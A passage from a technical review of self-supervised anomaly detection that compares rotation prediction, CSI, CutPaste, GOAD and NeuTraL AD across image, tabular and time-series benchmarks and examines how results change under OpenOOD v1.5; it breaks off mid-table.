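The modified version of CSI pulls these copies towards the original image instead of predicting their rotation, and treats all other rotated copies as before. The average for unclear images rose from 86.4% to 90.1%, and for unclear aeroplanes from 73.1% to 84.2%. For images with a clear orientation, the average rose only from 94.7% to 95.1%. Because unclear images are a minority, the overall gain on one-class CIFAR-10 was small, from 94.3% to 94.8%. The gain was 0.9 points on the CIFAR-100 superclasses and 0.6 points on cats and dogs.

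This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlations because it changes the treatment of particular images and improves the results mainly on those images. It still does not separate two of the explanations, because the modification fixes two problems at once. A rotated copy that looks normal is a bad stand-in for an anomaly, and training the network to push it away would do harm. Its rotation label is also impossible to predict, which would make the rotation head less reliable on normal images.

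Wang and colleagues conclude that rotation helps if it produces images unlike those already in the data. They recommend estimating how often a transformation occurs in the training set before building a task on it. This frequency can differ between classes. In images of house numbers, their procedure classified nearly half of the zeros as vertically flipped, as expected, since a 0 looks the same upside down. Rotation may also be less likely to produce unfamiliar images in more varied datasets. The procedure marked 28.9% of Tiny ImageNet as having no clear orientation, while hand labelling put the share in CIFAR-10 at 9.1%.

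Their conclusion fits rotation prediction better than it fits contrastive learning. When Sohn and colleagues randomly rotated the training images, rotation prediction did badly, but contrasting the rotated copies still worked well. Contrastive training can therefore benefit from rotation even when the rotated copies are no more abnormal than the originals. Neither the stand-in explanation nor the failure explanation accounts for this.

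#### The "geometric bias" of the benchmarks

Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation* that the best one-class detectors owe their results to a bias in the benchmarks, whose photographs rarely show animals or cars upside down. Their counterexample is SPARK, a set of synthetic images of satellites and debris in orbit, where objects appear at any angle.

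Their own detector takes features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and, instead of rotating images, creates artificial anomalies by slightly changing the features of normal images. It reached an AUROC of 77% on SPARK, compared with 69% for an earlier method that changes the pixels. Both figures are the best values reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

Hermary and colleagues left rotation-based detectors out of their experiments because such detectors exploit the bias. They therefore did not show that these detectors fail on SPARK, although this is plausible and SPARK would have been a good dataset for testing it.

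Their ablation is more useful for judging the stand-in explanation, because it involves no rotations for the network to recognise. They trained detectors on CIFAR-10 using different kinds of stand-ins, with and without a contrastive loss that separates normal features from those of the stand-ins.

| How the stand-ins were made | AUROC without the contrastive loss | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian noise added to the features | 77.5% | 73.7% |
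| Learned scaling and shifting of each feature | 68.4% | 61.4% |
| Learned linear change that mixes the features | 76.8% | 83.4% |

Training against stand-ins can thus produce a working detector without an auxiliary task. But pushing normal features away from stand-ins improved detection with only one of the three kinds and worsened it with the other two. Even the best result is well below the 94.3% that CSI reaches on the same test without pretraining, so rotated images seem to provide something that these artificial changes do not.

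## Tests on product defects, tables and time series

A network can learn to predict a screw's rotation without learning to detect scratches, because a scratch doesn't make the screw's orientation harder to recognize. A row of blood-test results has no orientation to predict. Developers who wanted to use auxiliary tasks on such data had to replace rotation with another alteration, which is hard to choose using normal data alone.

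### Pasted patches as imitation defects

MVTec AD, the collection of product photographs that includes the transistors mentioned earlier, covers ten kinds of object, such as bottles and screws, and five textures, such as carpet and wood. A detector trains on 60 to 391 normal images of one category, then must separate new normal images from defective ones. The defects are often small, such as a crack in a bottle.

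*CutPaste* (Li, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) first tried rotation prediction on this dataset, using the two-stage approach of Sohn and colleagues with a Gaussian as the detector. The mean AUROC was 73.1%. Rotation prediction did very well on toothbrushes (99.1%) but worse than guessing on screws (35.8%) and carpet (29.7%), where the detector tended to rate defective images as more normal than defect-free ones. The screws lie at different angles in the photographs, which partly explains the low score on them. But the capsules are all aligned, and the AUROC on them was still only 71.8%.

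CutPaste makes an imitation defect by cutting a small rectangle out of a normal image, sometimes rotating it or slightly changing its colours, and pasting it back at a random position. A network then learns to tell the altered images from the originals. A second version pastes long, thin strips that look more like scratches. The best version trains the network to distinguish between normal images, images with a pasted rectangle and images with a pasted strip. All versions use the same Gaussian detector.

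The table gives mean AUROC over five runs.

| Training task | Textures | Objects | All 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 62.3% | 78.6% | 73.1% |
| Detecting a grey rectangle | 64.9% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| Detecting a thin strip of random colour | 92.5% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| Detecting a pasted rectangle | 91.7% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Detecting a pasted strip | 95.7% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
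| Three classes | 97.0% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

Filling the rectangle with a random colour instead of grey raised the mean from 71.3% to 76.1%, and filling it with part of the same image raised it to 90.9%. A network can detect a grey rectangle by its colour alone, but a piece of carpet pasted into a carpet image has the right colours and texture, so the network has to detect where the pattern breaks.

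The shape of the patch matters too, and the better shape depends on the product. Strips did better on carpet, scoring 94.6% against 67.9% for rectangles, but rectangles did better on cables, scoring 87.1% against 78.8% for strips.

Li and colleagues also asked whether CutPaste works because the pasted patches look like real defects. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, the altered images hardly overlapped with the real defects, but both lay apart from the normal images. They concluded that learning to find irregularities helps a network detect defects that the imitations do not closely resemble. Such plots can distort distances, so the evidence is only suggestive.

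Training on 64×64-pixel pieces of each image lets the detector also show where a defect is. It scores overlapping pieces of a test image and combines the results into a map, which separated defective pixels from normal ones with an AUROC of 96.0%.

CutPaste does not transfer to the one-class CIFAR-10 test, where the anomalies are objects of other classes rather than surface defects. The version with pasted rectangles scored 69.4% there, compared with 91.3% for rotation prediction with the same kind of detector. Pretrained features also leave less room for CutPaste to improve results on MVTec AD. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 94.5% without any training on the products, and fine-tuning it with CutPaste raised this to 96.6%. With features from an earlier layer, fine-tuning raised the score only from 96.8% to 97.1%.

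### Random transformations for tables

A table has no patches to cut out, and the order of its columns is usually arbitrary. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, therefore replaced rotation with random affine maps. Each map turns a row x into

T_m(x) = W_m x + b_m,

where W_m is a matrix of random numbers and b_m shifts the result. In their experiments on tables, b_m was zero. Quarter turns, flips and shifts of an image are special cases of such maps, since they only move pixel values around.

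Their detector, GOAD, usually uses 256 random matrices. One of the test tables contains six thyroid measurements for each patient, and each matrix turns these into 32 new numbers. A network f learns to predict which matrix produced them. This can reveal anomalies because the measurements in normal rows are related. For example, if two of them usually rise together, each matrix maps the normal rows to a limited region, and a row that breaks the pattern may land outside it.

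GOAD also changes the classifier. Golan and El-Yaniv's network can be confidently right about an anomaly by accident. GOAD instead computes a centre c_m for each transformation, the average of the features f(T_m(x)) over the training rows. Training moves each transformed row closer to its own centre than to any other, by at least a set margin. At test time, with d_k as the squared distance from the features of T_m(x) to centre k, the probability of the correct transformation is

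[exp(−d_m) + ε] / [Σₖ exp(−d_k) + Mε],

where M is the number of transformations and ε is a small constant. The anomaly score is the sum of −log of this probability over all the transformations.

The constant ε handles rows far from all the training data. Suppose there are two transformations and one feature, with centres at 0 and 4. If a row's first transformed version lands at −8, its squared distances from the centres are 64 and 144. Without ε, the probability of the correct transformation is practically 100%, because −8 is much closer to 0 than to 4, and the row looks normal. With ε set to one in a million, both exponentials are negligible compared with ε, and the probability falls to 50%. A row that lands at 0.5 keeps a probability of almost 100%.

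Bergman and Hoshen tested GOAD on two medical tables and two versions of a table of simulated network traffic. In the version called KDD, attacks outnumber ordinary connections and count as normal, while in KDDRev the attacks are the anomalies. Bergman and Hoshen set the threshold to raise as many alarms as there are anomalies, which requires knowing that number. Each missed anomaly then means one false alarm, so precision equals the share of anomalies caught, and the F1 score, which combines the two, has the same value. The figures for Deep SVDD and the isolation forest, an older method that isolates unusual rows by random splits, come from *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* by Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues (2021).

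| Detector, F1 score | Arrhythmia | Thyroid | KDD | KDDRev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 57.4% | 46.9% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 53.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Ensemble of autoencoders | 51.5% | 75.0% | 92.7% | 95.9% |
| GOAD | 52.0% | 74.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% |

GOAD clearly beat the autoencoders on the two large tables and tied with them on the two small ones. Its lead over Deep SVDD was less consistent, and on Arrhythmia the isolation forest beat GOAD by more than five points. On both medical tables, GOAD worked best with a linear network and a single pass through the training data, so deep learning contributed little to those results.

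The distances to centres may not be essential either. In *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021), an ordinary classifier trained on random transformations scored within three points of GOAD on three of the tables and about four points lower on KDDRev. The distances helped more on images. With Golan and El-Yaniv's geometric transformations, GOAD averaged 88.2% AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 86.0% for their Dirichlet score. Bergman and Hoshen re-ran the simple score and got 81.6%, close to the unexplained 82.3% that Hendrycks and colleagues list for Golan and El-Yaniv's detector. Random matrices did not work well on images because they scramble pixel positions.

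GOAD transforms tables with random matrices, but its results still depend on the choice of network design. *Beyond Individual Input for Deep Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data* (2023) reports results for three designs, taken from GOAD's settings for Thyroid, KDDRev and KDD. F1 on Thyroid was 72.5%, 17.2% and 32.9% respectively. On Optdigits, a table of handwritten digits, the order reversed, with the Thyroid design at 0.3% and the other two at 45.8% and 36.5%. It remains uncertain how much auxiliary tasks help on tables in general. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023), who tried several tasks on 26 tables, contrast this with the improvements in images and text.

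### Learned transformations

Qiu and colleagues train the transformations along with the detector. In their method, NeuTraL AD, each transformation is a small neural network that produces an altered version of a table row or time series. Another network, the encoder, turns the original and all the altered versions into features.

Learning the transformations creates a new danger, since the network can make its own task trivial. If it only has to predict which transformation was used, each transformation can ignore its input and output a fixed code. The prediction is then always correct, for anomalies as well. With SimCLR's loss, the transformations can leave the data unchanged, which makes any two versions of an input easy to match. Qiu and colleagues prove that neither shortcut minimises their own loss. For an input x with transformed versions x₁, …, x_K, the loss is

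−Σₖ log [ h(xₖ, x) / (h(xₖ, x) + Σ_{l≠k} h(xₖ, x_l)) ],

where h(a, b) = exp(sim(a, b)/τ), and sim and the temperature τ work as in SimCLR. The loss is low if each version resembles the original and differs from the other versions. It needs no other images or rows for comparison, so the detector can use the same formula as its anomaly score.

For example, with three transformations and a temperature of 0.5, a normal input scores 1.41 if each transformed version has a similarity of 0.8 to the original and 0.2 to each of the other two versions. An anomaly scores 3.30 if all its similarities are 0.5.

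Qiu and colleagues compared twelve learned transformations with twelve they had designed by hand. They used each class in turn as the normal data. The table gives mean AUROC.

| Time series | Designed by hand | GOAD | Learned | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Arabic digits | 96.7% | 94.7% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Movements for directing aircraft | 78.4% | 87.1% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| Pen strokes of written characters | 97.9% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
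| Walking, running, sawing and mimed seizures | 80.4% | 76.7% | 92.6% | 85.8% |
| Badminton and squash strokes | 87.7% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 84.7% |

The hand-designed transformations beat the learned ones only on the racket sports data, by about a point, and did 16 points worse on the aircraft signals. When all classes but one were normal, the learned transformations did worse than the local outlier factor, an older method based on nearest neighbours, on spoken digits (85.1% against 93.1%) and pen strokes (87.4% against 90.3%).

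NeuTraL AD had the highest F1 score on each of the four tables (60.3%, 76.8%, 99.3% and 99.1%). It used 11 transformations, far fewer than GOAD.

For the time series results, Qiu and colleagues used labelled data, 10% of the test set, to choose whether each learned network should replace the input, add to it or multiply it. A user with only normal data could not do this. The choice may matter little, since the three forms performed similarly with more than about ten transformations on the two datasets they examined. The results varied more with four or fewer.

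### Choosing the alteration after the fact

In *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) argue that auxiliary tasks succeed when the chosen alteration resembles the anomalies in the test. They treat the alteration as a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer fixes before training, and accuse the field of choosing it to suit the test, which creates an illusion of success. They point out that some papers even change it between datasets. Outlier exposure, for example, used different outliers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

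They compared 13 alterations on 420 detection tasks. In 360 tasks, one class of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10 is normal and another class is anomalous. In the other 60, they created the anomalies by erasing a patch, turning the image upside down or inverting its colours.

The experiments used three detectors. An alteration predictor works like Golan and El-Yaniv's network. A denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild the original image from an altered one, and its score is its error in rebuilding a test image. DeepSAD pulls normal images towards a central point and pushes altered ones away. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 for two of these detectors. "Geometric mix" combines rotations, flips and shifts.

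| Detector | Alteration in training | Erased patches | Upside down | Inverted colours | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration predictor | Erased patch | 79.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Alteration predictor | Upside down | 63.9% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Alteration predictor | Inverted colours | 64.5% | 71.7% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
| Alteration predictor | Geometric mix | 76.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
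| Denoising autoencoder | Erased patch | 97.4% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Denoising autoencoder | Upside down | 77.1% | 86.5% | 77.2% | 69.1% |
| Denoising autoencoder | Inverted colours | 74.6% | 66.3% | 97.0% | 69.0% |
| Denoising autoencoder | Geometric mix | 81.3% | 72.6% | 72.4% | 62.1% |

Each detector did best on the artificial anomalies when trained with the same alteration that had produced them. Training with a different alteration can be worse than using none. Yoo and colleagues also trained the autoencoder and DeepSAD without altered images. When the anomalies had erased patches, nine of the 13 alterations made the autoencoder significantly worse than it was without any, and only the three that change a small part of the image helped. The researchers could not make this comparison for the alteration predictor, which cannot work without alterations.

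The strength of the corruption used in training matters as well as its type. The artificial anomalies had erased patches averaging about 20% of the image's width. Training the autoencoder with erased patches up to 40% of the width improved detection, but patches of 60% or more made it worse.

A better average can also hide worse detection of some classes. With aeroplanes as the normal class, training on rotated copies made DeepSAD better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which the plain version had detected more easily. Yoo and colleagues suggest that rotated aeroplanes teach the network to flag other images with sky, which would not help with cars and trucks because they stand on the ground.

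House numbers give a clear example of rotation matching the anomaly, since a rotated 6 looks like a 9. With 6 as normal and 9 as the anomaly, a plain autoencoder scored 54.9%. One trained on rotated 6s scored 90.3%, because it rebuilt each 9 as a 6 and so made large errors.

The 60 artificial tasks show that the choice of alteration can decide the result, but this is close to circular, since in the best cases the same function produces both the training alterations and the test anomalies. The tasks with real classes are a fairer test, and they weaken the criticism of rotation. Rotation gave the largest gain of all 13 alterations for both the autoencoder and DeepSAD, so its success was not a lucky match with one dataset. But all four datasets mostly show things with a usual way up, so they cannot show that rotation works more widely. Yoo and colleagues also don't independently measure how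 much a rotated ship resembles a frog, and saying that rotation works because it matches the anomalies explains little if the only evidence of a match is that it works.

Choosing settings remains a practical problem even if alterations help for other reasons. In ordinary classification, a developer sets aside some labelled images, tries several settings and keeps the one with the fewest errors. With only normal images, the developer can count false alarms but not missed anomalies, and so can't calculate AUROC to compare settings. Accuracy on the auxiliary task is no substitute, because a network can detect a grey rectangle almost perfectly and still miss real defects. Klüttermann, Gupta and Müller (2025) find in *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms* that the choice of settings in anomaly detection is often overlooked or biased, which inflates results.

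### Choosing without labelled anomalies

NeuTraL AD learns its transformations, so no one has to choose rotation or blur by hand, but it still relies on assumptions. Its loss favours transformed versions that resemble the original and differ from each other, and nothing in normal data guarantees that these expose the anomalies that matter. Its developers do not expect it to help on images, where good hand-made transformations exist.

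Some selection rules need no labels. Tack and colleagues' rule favours alterations that make normal images look most abnormal. It uses only normal data, so its choice is the same whether the user is looking for frogs or scratches. In *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023), Yoo, Akoglu and another colleague proposed a more flexible rule. It adjusts an alteration's settings, such as the size of the erased patch, until the normal and altered training images together resemble a second, unlabelled set of images. On 41 tasks, it outperformed detectors whose settings had to be chosen without labels. It also found different settings for different anomalies when the normal images were the same.

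The rule works only if the unlabelled set contains anomalies. That is a reasonable assumption for a factory with a backlog of uninspected photographs. But the rule solves the problem only for kinds of anomaly that have already occurred, so a detector tuned on scratches may miss dents that first appear later.

Many recent studies of anomalies in networks of linked items also used labels to choose their settings, according to *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection (Abstract Reprint)* (Li, Wang and van Leeuwen, 2026). The paper proposes a rule for choosing settings without labels and tests it with ten detectors.

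Prior knowledge is often the most practical basis for choosing an auxiliary task. An engineer who expects scratches has good reason to train on pasted strips, and doesn't need labelled examples to know that rotation is a poor choice for screws. Using this knowledge is legitimate, but it makes the detector partly specialised. CutPaste's results on cables and carpet show that even a sensible idea of what a defect looks like can suit one product and not another. Combining several kinds of imitation defect reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

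### Anomalies in the training data

Most of these detectors assume that every training example is normal, but in practice some faulty products get into the training set unnoticed. All of Sohn and colleagues' detectors did worse with such contamination. Bergman and Hoshen found that GOAD got worse only gradually on three tables as they added anomalies, and on KDD it did better than an earlier deep detector at every contamination level they tried.

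A detector can also try to find the hidden anomalies. Qiu's doctoral thesis, *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection with Neural Transformations*, describes a training method that alternates between guessing which examples are anomalous and updating the detector with those guesses. Early mistakes can reinforce themselves, for instance if the detector keeps treating a rare but normal product as faulty.

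Das and Bhuyan (2026), in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, combine this kind of protection with synthetic defects. They generate an irregular, cloud-like mask and blend part of an unrelated image into a normal one inside the mask, at a random opacity. These defects are more varied than CutPaste's rectangles. During training, they give less weight to examples with unusually high losses, assuming that many of them are mislabelled.

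Das and Bhuyan accept that synthetic defects may not match real ones and can teach the network to detect traces of the generation process. They therefore add a few real, labelled defects. Their detector combines how far an image deviates from normal, how uncertain the network is, and how strongly it marks part of the image as defective. They report better results than competing methods at various levels of contamination on MVTec AD and on VisA, another defect benchmark.

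The uncertainty signal is highest when the network gives an image a 50% chance of being defective, and equally low at 1% and 99%. Because the final score multiplies the three signals, low uncertainty can reduce the score of an image that the network rates as almost certainly defective.

The labelled defects also change the problem that Yoo and colleagues describe, because even a few let the developer compare alterations by how well they help detect real faults. This comparison covers only the kinds of fault already found.

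## Independent re-runs and larger image sets

A detector's score can differ between papers by as much as a new auxiliary task seems to improve it. Golan and El-Yaniv report a mean AUROC of 86.0% for their detector on one-class CIFAR-10, while Hendrycks and colleagues list it at 82.3%.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because a few classes account for most of it. Cars score 95.7% in one paper and 84.8% in the other, trucks 91.3% and 83.4%, and horses 95.5% and 88.7%. Golan and El-Yaniv's standard error was half a point or less for every class.

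The scoring rule is a more likely reason. In the first version of their paper, from May 2018, Golan and El-Yaniv used only the simple score, which is the average probability of the correct transformation. They added the Dirichlet score later. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the preprint and may have copied an early figure from it. They say that their rotation-only network and their outlier baseline share the backbone and training settings of their main method, but they do not say this of Golan and El-Yaniv's detector. Bergman and Hoshen's re-run of the simple score gave 81.6%, which is close to 82.3%. However, the 3.7-point gap fits less well with Golan and El-Yaniv's description of the simple score as only slightly worse than the Dirichlet score.

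If this explanation is right, 82.3% is the fairer figure for comparing 4 rotations with 72 transformations, because the rotation-only network of Hendrycks and colleagues, which reached 83.3%, also used a simple score. Golan and El-Yaniv's complete method would be more fairly represented by 86.0%.

### Crediting the task or the network

The value of a task can depend heavily on the network, as translation prediction shows. Tack and colleagues re-ran two of the 2019 detectors on CSI's ResNet-18. The table compares the new one-class CIFAR-10 results with the originals.

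| Network and training settings | Rotation alone | Rotation and translation | Gain from translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, Hendrycks and colleagues | 83.3% | 90.1% | 6.8 points |
| ResNet-18, Tack and colleagues | 88.4% | 89.8% | 1.4 points |
| Gain from the second set-up | 5.1 points | −0.3 points | |

AUROC rises by 6.5 points from the weakest result to the ResNet-18 result with both tasks, but the contribution of each change depends on which is made first. Adding translation first raises AUROC by 6.8 points, and switching to ResNet-18 then lowers it by 0.3. Switching to ResNet-18 first raises AUROC by 5.1 points, and adding translation then raises it by another 1.4.

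"Network" here also includes the training schedule and other settings, which changed at the same time. Sohn and colleagues got 86.8% from a rotation head in another set-up. Rotation prediction alone has therefore scored from 83% to almost 89% on this test, a wider range than CSI's 4.2-point lead over the best result of 2019. CSI's lead is still credible because Tack and colleagues re-ran the older detectors on CSI's network and found a gap of 4.5 points.

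### How OpenOOD v1.5 controls the comparison

Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 to compare detectors under the same conditions. It covers only the labelled setting, so it does not retest the one-class results. The normal data for each detector is CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 or ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-1K is the standard ImageNet, with a thousand classes and 1.2 million training images, and ImageNet-200 contains 200 of those classes.

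On the three smaller sets, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the data and average three runs. On ImageNet-1K they use a ResNet-50 and a single run. If a detector needs special training and has no official ImageNet-1K network, they train a pretrained classifier for another 30 passes. They follow a method's official settings whenever possible, so the conditions are not identical throughout.

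The benchmark also restricts which images a developer may use for tuning. Some earlier researchers chose settings by looking at the test anomalies, which inflates the results. Zhang and colleagues set aside separate anomalies for tuning. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures from 20 categories that do not appear in the test. They also use these pictures to decide which saved copy of the network to evaluate.

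They also removed images that did not belong among the anomalies, taking out 1,203 pictures from Tiny ImageNet that overlapped with the CIFAR classes and 1,305 from the scene collection Places365. This deals with the overlap between Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that Ahmed and Courville had criticised.

Near and far anomalies get separate averages. For both ImageNet sets, the near group consists of SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and NINCO (5,879 hand-checked images). The far group consists of textures, pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and the varied OpenImage-O collection.

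### Rotation prediction on four datasets

The table compares MSP on an ordinary classifier with the two-headed rotation detector of Hendrycks and colleagues and with CSI.

| Normal data | Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation prediction | 92.7% | 96.6% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CSI | 89.5% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
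| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 80.3% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Rotation prediction | 76.4% | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CSI | 71.5% | 66.3% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | MSP | 83.3% | 90.1% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Rotation prediction | 81.6% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | Rotation prediction | 76.5% | 90.0% | 76.6% |

The original result holds up well on CIFAR-10. Rotation prediction gains 4.7 points on near anomalies and 5.9 on far ones, similar to the average gain of 4.8 points in 2019, although the network and most of the test sets are different. Among the methods that train without outliers, it scores highest on near anomalies and practically ties with LogitNorm for the highest score on far ones. LogitNorm keeps the classifier from becoming overconfident by fixing the length of its output vector.

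Rotation prediction beats MSP on far anomalies for all four datasets. The gain is largest on CIFAR-100, at 10.6 points, and rotation prediction scores highest there among the methods Zhang and colleagues ran.

The gain on near anomalies seen with CIFAR-10 does not hold on the other datasets. Rotation prediction lowers the score by 3.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by almost two on ImageNet-200. Both losses are many times the standard deviation across runs, which was at most 0.2 points. The half-point gain on ImageNet-1K comes from a single run and could be due to chance. In the labelled setting, only the CIFAR-10 results support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues about anomalies close to the training data.

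Classification accuracy barely changes, with the largest difference a loss of 1.2 points on CIFAR-100.

#### Why near anomalies are harder

The size of the dataset cannot explain the loss on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10, at the same resolution. But CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so the network probably learns general cues to orientation that also work on unfamiliar objects. Its rotation errors would then do little to distinguish near anomalies, which mostly show unfamiliar objects, from normal images. The detector still adds those errors to the score from the class head, which would make the ranking less accurate.

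Textures and house numbers both belong to the far group of anomalies for CIFAR. A texture has no usual way up, so the network predicts its rotation badly, and the rotation score flags it as anomalous.

Scoring the same network with its class head alone would be an easy test of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues score with both heads together, so their table cannot show whether rotation training made the class probabilities worse on near anomalies or adding the rotation score made the combined score worse. In Ahmed and Courville's smaller experiments, rotation training improved the class probabilities.

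#### Detectors that need no extra training

MSP is also a weak baseline on ImageNet. Many newer detectors take an ordinary classifier and change only how they compute the score. Maximum logit uses the largest output before softmax. ReAct limits unusually large values in the network's features, and ASH removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

| Detector | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
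|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 82.9% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| ReAct | 81.9% | 92.3% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 82.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Rotation prediction | 81.6% | 92.6% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

On ImageNet-1K, using the maximum logit, which skips the softmax step, brings almost the whole gain of rotation prediction. ASH beats rotation prediction by 5.7 points on far anomalies. On CIFAR-100, however, maximum logit reaches 79.7% on far anomalies, almost nine points below rotation prediction. The auxiliary task therefore has a clear advantage on the small images, but on the large ones a better scoring method helps about as much or more.

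Zhang and colleagues observe the same pattern for special training methods in general, and suggest that such methods might need larger networks or longer training on ImageNet. This is plausible for rotation prediction on ImageNet-1K, since adding the task to an already trained classifier for 30 passes is a much lighter intervention than training with it from the start. But the near-OOD score also fell on ImageNet-200, where the networks were trained from scratch.

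A developer could apply ASH to a rotation-trained network, but Zhang and colleagues report no results for that combination. They did combine ASH with data augmentation. AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each training image, raised MSP's near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K from 76.0% to 77.5%, a larger gain than rotation prediction brought. AugMix with ASH reached 82.2%, the best near-OOD score they found.

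#### New objects or new kinds of picture

A far-OOD score can also partly reflect how the images look. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on ImageNet in which blurred photographs, drawings and newly collected photographs of the known classes count as normal. Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points for most detectors, including a drop from 76.0% to 60.8% for MSP. Many detectors apparently score drawings of known objects as anomalous. The far-OOD gains of rotation prediction could have the same weakness, though its better accuracy on blurred and noisy CIFAR-10 images suggests otherwise.

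Rotation prediction is also slower. Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that can take orders of magnitude longer at test time than the simplest detectors. Processing the rotated copies should by itself make it only about four or five times slower.

### CSI without labels

CSI does much worse in OpenOOD v1.5 than in its own paper. Tack and colleagues found that the labelled version classified CIFAR-10 more accurately than an ordinary network. In the benchmark, CSI loses almost 4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and almost 16 on CIFAR-100, where it is also much worse than MSP at detecting anomalies.

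This is probably because OpenOOD runs the version of CSI that doesn't use labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues write in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, that they used CSI in a fully unsupervised setting. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100, 61.2%, is nearly the same as the 61.6% in v1.5. On CIFAR-10, the 91.2% is also close to the 90.2% that Tack and colleagues got by fitting a linear classifier to features learned without labels.

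On this reading, the CIFAR-10 result agrees with the original result. Tack and colleagues reported 89.2% for unlabelled CSI against CIFAR-100, and OpenOOD v1.5 reports 89.5% for its near-OOD average, which includes CIFAR-100. The comparison with MSP is then uneven, because the MSP network was trained with labels. It is still impressive that CSI beats MSP on CIFAR-10 without them.

The CIFAR-100 result is a more serious warning. CSI scored only 66.3% on far anomalies, and differences in access to labels may not fully explain this. Contrastive learning has to distinguish a hundred classes without labels, using 500 images of each. Training time may also have mattered, since the first version of OpenOOD set 100 passes as its standard for methods that need training, whereas Tack and colleagues used 1,000. Neither version of OpenOOD tests the labelled CSI, so their results do not contradict those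 published for it.

CSI has no scores on either ImageNet set because Zhang and colleagues did not have enough computing power to train it. In the first OpenOOD, training and testing CSI on CIFAR-100 took about five and a half hours, compared with 45 minutes for a method that only adds a second output branch to a classifier. Tack and colleagues trained CSI on at most 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10, so these comparisons include no results for CSI trained on a million images.

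### What changed between the two versions

The first version of OpenOOD (2022) ran each method once and did not include rotation prediction. Comparing it with v1.5 shows which results depend on how the test is set up.

| Normal data | Detector | First version, near / far | v1.5, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 86.9% / 89.6% | 88.0% / 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CSI | 89.1% / 92.5% | 89.5% / 92.0% |
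| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 76.4% / 75.2% | 94.8% / 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 80.1% / 77.6% | 80.3% / 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CSI | 70.8% / 66.3% | 71.5% / 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 63.7% / 71.0% | 88.3% / 81.4% |

Scores for MSP and CSI changed by about a point at most, even though house numbers replaced pictures of clothing in the far group. Scores for outlier exposure rose by 10 to 25 points.

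The training outliers explain most of that rise. Yang and colleagues used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which includes some of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outliers, so including pictures of normal classes among them lowers its confidence on normal images too. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 51.4%. For v1.5, Zhang and colleagues chose 597 other ImageNet categories that match neither the CIFAR classes nor the test anomalies, and accuracy recovered to 76.8%.

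Yang and colleagues concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary, but noted that their outliers were impure and that they had not tuned most of the methods to such data. On CIFAR-10, CSI easily beats outlier exposure in the 2022 table but loses to it in the later one, by about five points on near anomalies and four on far ones.

The first version also tested CSI on handwritten digits. On near anomalies, which were letters and pictures of clothing, MSP reached 91.5% and CSI only 75.8%. Rotation is poorly suited to digits such as 0 and 6, although the lack of labels may have hurt CSI here as well.

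### Retesting supervision with outliers

Ruff and colleagues retrained the outlier-exposure baseline and found that the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that self-supervision can beat full supervision did not hold. They used the same normal images and outliers as in 2019, averaged ten runs, and also tried other classifiers.

| Detector | Trained with outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
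| Best self-supervised detector of 2019 | No | 90.1% | 85.7% |
| The same with outlier exposure | Yes | 95.6% | – |
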